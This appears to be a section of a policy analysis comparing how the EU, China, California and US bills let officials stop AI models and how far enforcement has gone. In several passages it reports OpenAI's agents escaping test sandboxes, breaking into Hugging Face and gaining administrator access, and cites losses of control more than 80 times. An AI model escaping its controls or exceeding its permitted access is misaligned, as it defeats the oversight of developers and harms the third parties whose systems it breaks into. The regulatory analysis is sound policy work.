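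Anthropic took the opposite approach in a confidential draft bill that Politico published in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. A judge in Washington would then decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

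| Power | Who decides | Test | When the company is heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 injunction (never law) | Court | Violation that threatens irreparable injury | Normally before the order |
| EU Article 93 | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | Normally before, unless urgent |
| China's deep synthesis rules | Responsible department | Significant information security risk | Not specified |
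| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | After the order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Court | Imminent risk of a listed catastrophe | Normally before the order |

The June order is the best argument for involving a court, because a government that can stop a model in secret can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic said at the time that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

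The draft's weakness is the word "imminent". Suppose evaluators find before release that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Thousands of people might die, but nobody is known to be planning an attack. The government could argue that release would create the danger at once, and the company could answer that no attack was about to happen. If the judge agreed with the company and it published the weights, a later ruling against it would come too late. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to block the release of a dangerous model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic promised a revision after similar criticism from safety advocates, but the promise concerned the wording that would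 override state laws.

Judges should decide whether a long ban is justified, but requiring their approval before an emergency stop works poorly. Congress could let an official stop a model for a short period, such as 14 days, on evidence of serious danger, and require a judge to approve anything longer. The Kill Switch Act comes close to this, but its orders don't expire, so the company has to start the court case itself.

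### The cost of stopping a model

Stopping a research job delays research, but stopping a model that hospitals and firms use can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. The June order targeted foreign nationals, but American customers also lost access to both models.

SB 1047 told developers to consider, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but did not require them to plan for it. Its definition of full shutdown was also all or nothing, although developers could have taken smaller steps voluntarily. The Kill Switch Act would direct the Secretary to consider a range of measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

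Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge letters and prioritise scans, and the developer discovers that the model breaks into other systems when it can run code. The developer could switch off code execution for everyone, and the hospital might not notice. If the model were sending harmful instructions in ordinary text, the developer might have to stop it completely and offer the previous version. The previous version would help only if it lacked the same fault, the developer had kept enough computers ready to run it, and the hospital had already tried it. In the EU, the maker of a certified medical tool could include the replacement model in the tool's original conformity assessment, so that switching to it would not count as an unplanned modification.

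The switch should also be designed differently for experiments and for services that people's lives depend on. Control Room stops everything when it fails, which is sensible for experiments. In a hospital, a fault in the safety system would then cut off the service, making that system an obvious target for anyone who wanted to cause an outage. A hospital service should instead fall back to something simpler.

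Dependence on a model also affects whether officials will use their power to stop it. An official who expects patients to die if the model stops will wait for stronger evidence, and the developer knows this. Regular drills, in which important customers work without the model for a few hours, would show officials how much harm a shutdown would do and give hospitals a reason to fix their backups before a real one.

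## Which duties have been enforced

The US government stopped two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it used export law rather than a safety law. By early December 2026, neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 had led to a publicly reported fine against a frontier developer.

A law can be in force without being enforced. If no company has been fined, that may be because companies complied or because no authority checked. The table therefore lists separately whether a duty applies, whether companies seem to comply, whether an authority has investigated, and whether it has imposed a sanction. Where an entry is "None known", officials may still have acted in private.

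| Duty, as of December 2026 | In force | Signs of compliance | Investigation | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, including conformity assessment | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Not yet due | None possible | None possible |
| EU labelling of AI content | Since August 2026 | Too early to tell | None known | None known |
| EU ban on systems that make sexual images without consent | Since 2 December 2026 | Too early to tell | None known | None known |
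| EU duties for all general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Most large developers signed the Code of Practice | None known | None known |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Since August 2025 | Most large developers signed; OpenAI missed a required report | Requests for information | None known |
| China's algorithm filing | Since March 2022 | Providers must display filing numbers | Unclear | Unclear |
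| China's deep synthesis security assessment | Since January 2023 | Unclear | At least one case | Ruling published in September 2025 |
| China's labelling of AI content | Since January 2023; stricter standard since September 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| China's filing of generative models | Since August 2023 | 1,245 services accepted | Officials test services before launch | Officials can withhold acceptance |
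| China's rules for AI companions | Since July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| SB 1047 | Never | Never due | None possible | None possible |
| SB 53, safety framework and transparency report | Since January 2026 | Disputed in one case | Complaint from a watchdog group | None known |
| SB 53, incident reports and summaries of internal use | Since January 2026 | Mostly confidential | None known | None known |
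| SB 53, whistleblower protection | Since January 2026 | Unclear | None known | None known |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | From 2027 | Not yet due | None possible | None possible |

California has also passed two laws about auditors, which Moses describes. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of government-approved auditors, and the state has until 1 May 2027 to set the criteria for approving them. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI to join a public registry from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so the state has nothing yet to enforce against developers under either one.

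### China's published cases

On 16 September 2025, the CAC published ten "typical" enforcement cases on network security, personal information and AI, according to Digital Policy Alert. One concerned a technology company in the eastern Chinese province of Zhejiang and the security assessment that the deep synthesis rules require. Digital Policy Alert classifies the announcement as a ruling, so this duty is further along the scale than any duty in the EU or California.

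The duty to carry out an assessment is easy to enforce. An official who suspects a breach can ask for the assessment report, and if there isn't one, the breach is nearly proven. Nobody has to decide whether the tool is dangerous. It would be much harder to prove that a company's assessment had overlooked a serious risk.

One in ten of the listed cases concerns deep synthesis, but the share across all of the CAC's enforcement may differ, because regulators usually choose typical cases to warn other companies. A regulator that wanted to warn the makers of face-swapping apps would include one such case whether it had handled five or five hundred. For the same reason, the list cannot show what share of all cases concerned missing labels, prohibited content or missing filings. Calculating those shares would require every decision, and estimating how likely a company is to be caught would also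 require the number of inspections.

Published cases also leave out most of what happens without a formal decision. A company that adjusts its chatbot until officials accept it, or files because an app store refused its app, has yielded to state pressure without being penalized. The published cases therefore probably understate how much control officials have over AI services. They also don't show how much harm that control prevents. To estimate that, researchers would need data such as the number of face-swap frauds before and after the rules took effect.

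### The EU's requests for information

The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet because legislators postponed them. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could do little to a company that ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to open formal investigations, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

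Just before that date, researchers and civil society groups sent the Commission a letter urging it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and to examine biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a major incident.

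The Commission started with questions. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, Constantin reports. They covered three topics:

- security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of;
- evaluation by outsiders;
- how companies monitor the use of their models.

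Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. According to Stanciuc, the Commission also wanted to know whether the companies' agents had breached any EU-based organisations.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no proceedings, so enforcement of these duties had only reached the early stage of investigation.

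One of two legal problems for a case about the summer's break-ins would be the AI Act's exclusion for research and testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act applies that broadly.

The other problem is timing, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August. OpenAI's duties already applied, but a court might well refuse to uphold a fine for conduct that ended before the penalty was available. OpenAI's failure to report the escape in May raises the same difficulty, unless the duty to report continued until the company met it. A court would be more likely to uphold a fine for a failing that lasted beyond 2 August, such as a risk assessment that was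 still inadequate in October. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its requests, and those answers came after the powers took effect.

Politics may also slow the Commission down. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". OpenAI and Anthropic are also American, so the Commission might prefer to accept binding promises from them and close the case. This could make their testing safer sooner than a long court battle would, but other developers would learn more about what the law requires from a detailed decision.

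### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in effect for about a month when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

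OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when a high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

The two sides disagree about what OpenAI promised and about what its model could do. A judge could settle the first question as they would interpret a contract. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was by then at the advocacy group Encode, found the documents unambiguous. If he is right, OpenAI broke its promise regardless of how autonomous the model was.

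If OpenAI's reading is right, the state would have to show that the model was autonomous, which is much harder. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's judgement, but a high ranking does not prove that a model can work unsupervised for days.

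OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

The ambiguity may nevertheless help OpenAI, since a court could hesitate to fine a company for breaking a promise that reasonable people read in two ways. SB 53 thus gives developers a reason to write vaguely, whereas SB 1047's stricter rule on detail would have discouraged vague writing. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

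The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No outcome has become public since, so the office may have rejected the complaint or still be working on it. The Midas Project cannot take the matter further itself, because only the Attorney General can seek a fine under SB 53.

The rest of the law is even harder for outsiders to monitor. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summaries, which will also cover whistleblower reports, are not due until 2027, according to ObjectSecurity, a cybersecurity company. Until then, the lack of public information about incidents could mean that companies had nothing to report, that they failed to report incidents, or that officials have received many reports confidentially.

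### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in led to a much larger case. California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September, and at the end of that month he served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 30 September he told a business conference that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack.

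The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal bases in its heading, both much older than SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes under constant oversight, but that it actually removed safeguards, used a flawed test environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. The second is public nuisance, which covers hazards to a whole community, such as a factory that poisons a river. The state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

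According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

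No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. It also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

Bonta also had leverage over OpenAI because it needed his approval to restructure its business in 2025. After investigating for about a year and a half, he secured concessions that included a promise to prioritise safety, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general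 Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

OpenAI's duty to review each model is close to what SB 1047 would have imposed on every frontier developer. But OpenAI has this duty only because it began as a charity and wanted to change its structure. Google and Meta never had to make such an agreement with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, so OpenAI's agreement gives the state no power over them.

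The state's biggest case about frontier AI is built on general law rather than SB 53, California's law about frontier AI. The state had already said that the break-in was not reportable under SB 53, so to sue under that law the Attorney General would have had to show that OpenAI broke a promise in its published framework. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which overlaps with what an SB 53 claim would have had to show. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

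The older law may also allow larger penalties. Its civil penalty is normally at most $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 80 losses of control, the limit would be $200,000. If it counted one for each customer OpenAI had misled, and there were a million, the limit would be $2.5 billion. Judges have considerable freedom in how they count, so neither figure is a forecast.

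The state is also asking for a court order to make OpenAI stop its risky testing. This could achieve more than a fine, but no statute defines safe testing, so the judge would have to decide what it means. General law, like SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, can cover dangers that no legislature foresaw, but developers can't be sure what it requires until a court rules.

Private groups are trying the same approach. Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other organisations asked a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies cannot reliably control their models and "must be stopped". Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for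 groups that mainly fear a future catastrophe. According to Barmann, Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June, contending that it released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

California's proposed Assure Act would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). If it passes, a future Attorney General may not need nuisance law to bring a case like this one.

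### Does enforcement show which features transfer?

Of the three original instruments, only China's has a record of enforcement. That record is some reason to think its features would transfer best to frontier models, because a ruling proves that an official could identify a breach and act on it, which are two of the conditions for transfer. There is no such proof for the EU's conformity assessment for AI or SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

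But China's rules have been in force much longer. The CAC published the Zhejiang case two years and eight months after the deep synthesis rules took effect. SB 53 will reach that age in September 2028, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models will reach it in April 2029. December 2026 is too early to conclude that either is unenforceable.

China's rules also apply to far more companies. If 2 percent of providers broke a rule each year and officials caught all of them, there would be about 25 cases a year among the 1,245 generative AI services that the CAC has accepted, but only one every five years among ten frontier developers. A regulator of frontier models could therefore be as strict as the CAC and still publish very few cases.

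Some duties are easier to enforce than others. Whether a company has carried out a security assessment is close to a yes-or-no question, but the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the meaning of a phrase and an ability that nobody can measure well. Legislators could make frontier duties easier to enforce by writing more of them as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a developer filed its framework on time. They should be careful not to take this too far, because a company can file a worthless framework on time, and a regulator judged by its number of cases would have an incentive to pursue late paperwork and ignore bad safety plans.

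The Chinese state also has more control over the companies between a developer and its users, especially app stores. Other countries could copy the app stores' duty to check filings. Chinese officials' freedom to suspend a service on vague grounds would be harder to copy, and copying it would be undesirable.

The biggest difference is in the harms. The Zhejiang case concerned an assessment under rules that officials wrote with face-swapping in mind. Detecting that such an assessment is missing does not show that officials could detect a model that can help someone make a pathogen, and China's filing process does not test for that ability. The record is evidence that a state can enforce simple duties on many AI services, but not that those duties would make a frontier model safer.

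China and the EU now have similar labelling duties, so it will soon be possible to compare their enforcement more fairly. In the EU, providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add marks that software can read. If Chinese officials punish many companies for missing labels over the next two years and European officials punish few, the authorities and their powers will probably explain the difference, since the duties are nearly the same. If both punish many, the simplicity of the duty will look like the better explanation for why it is enforced.
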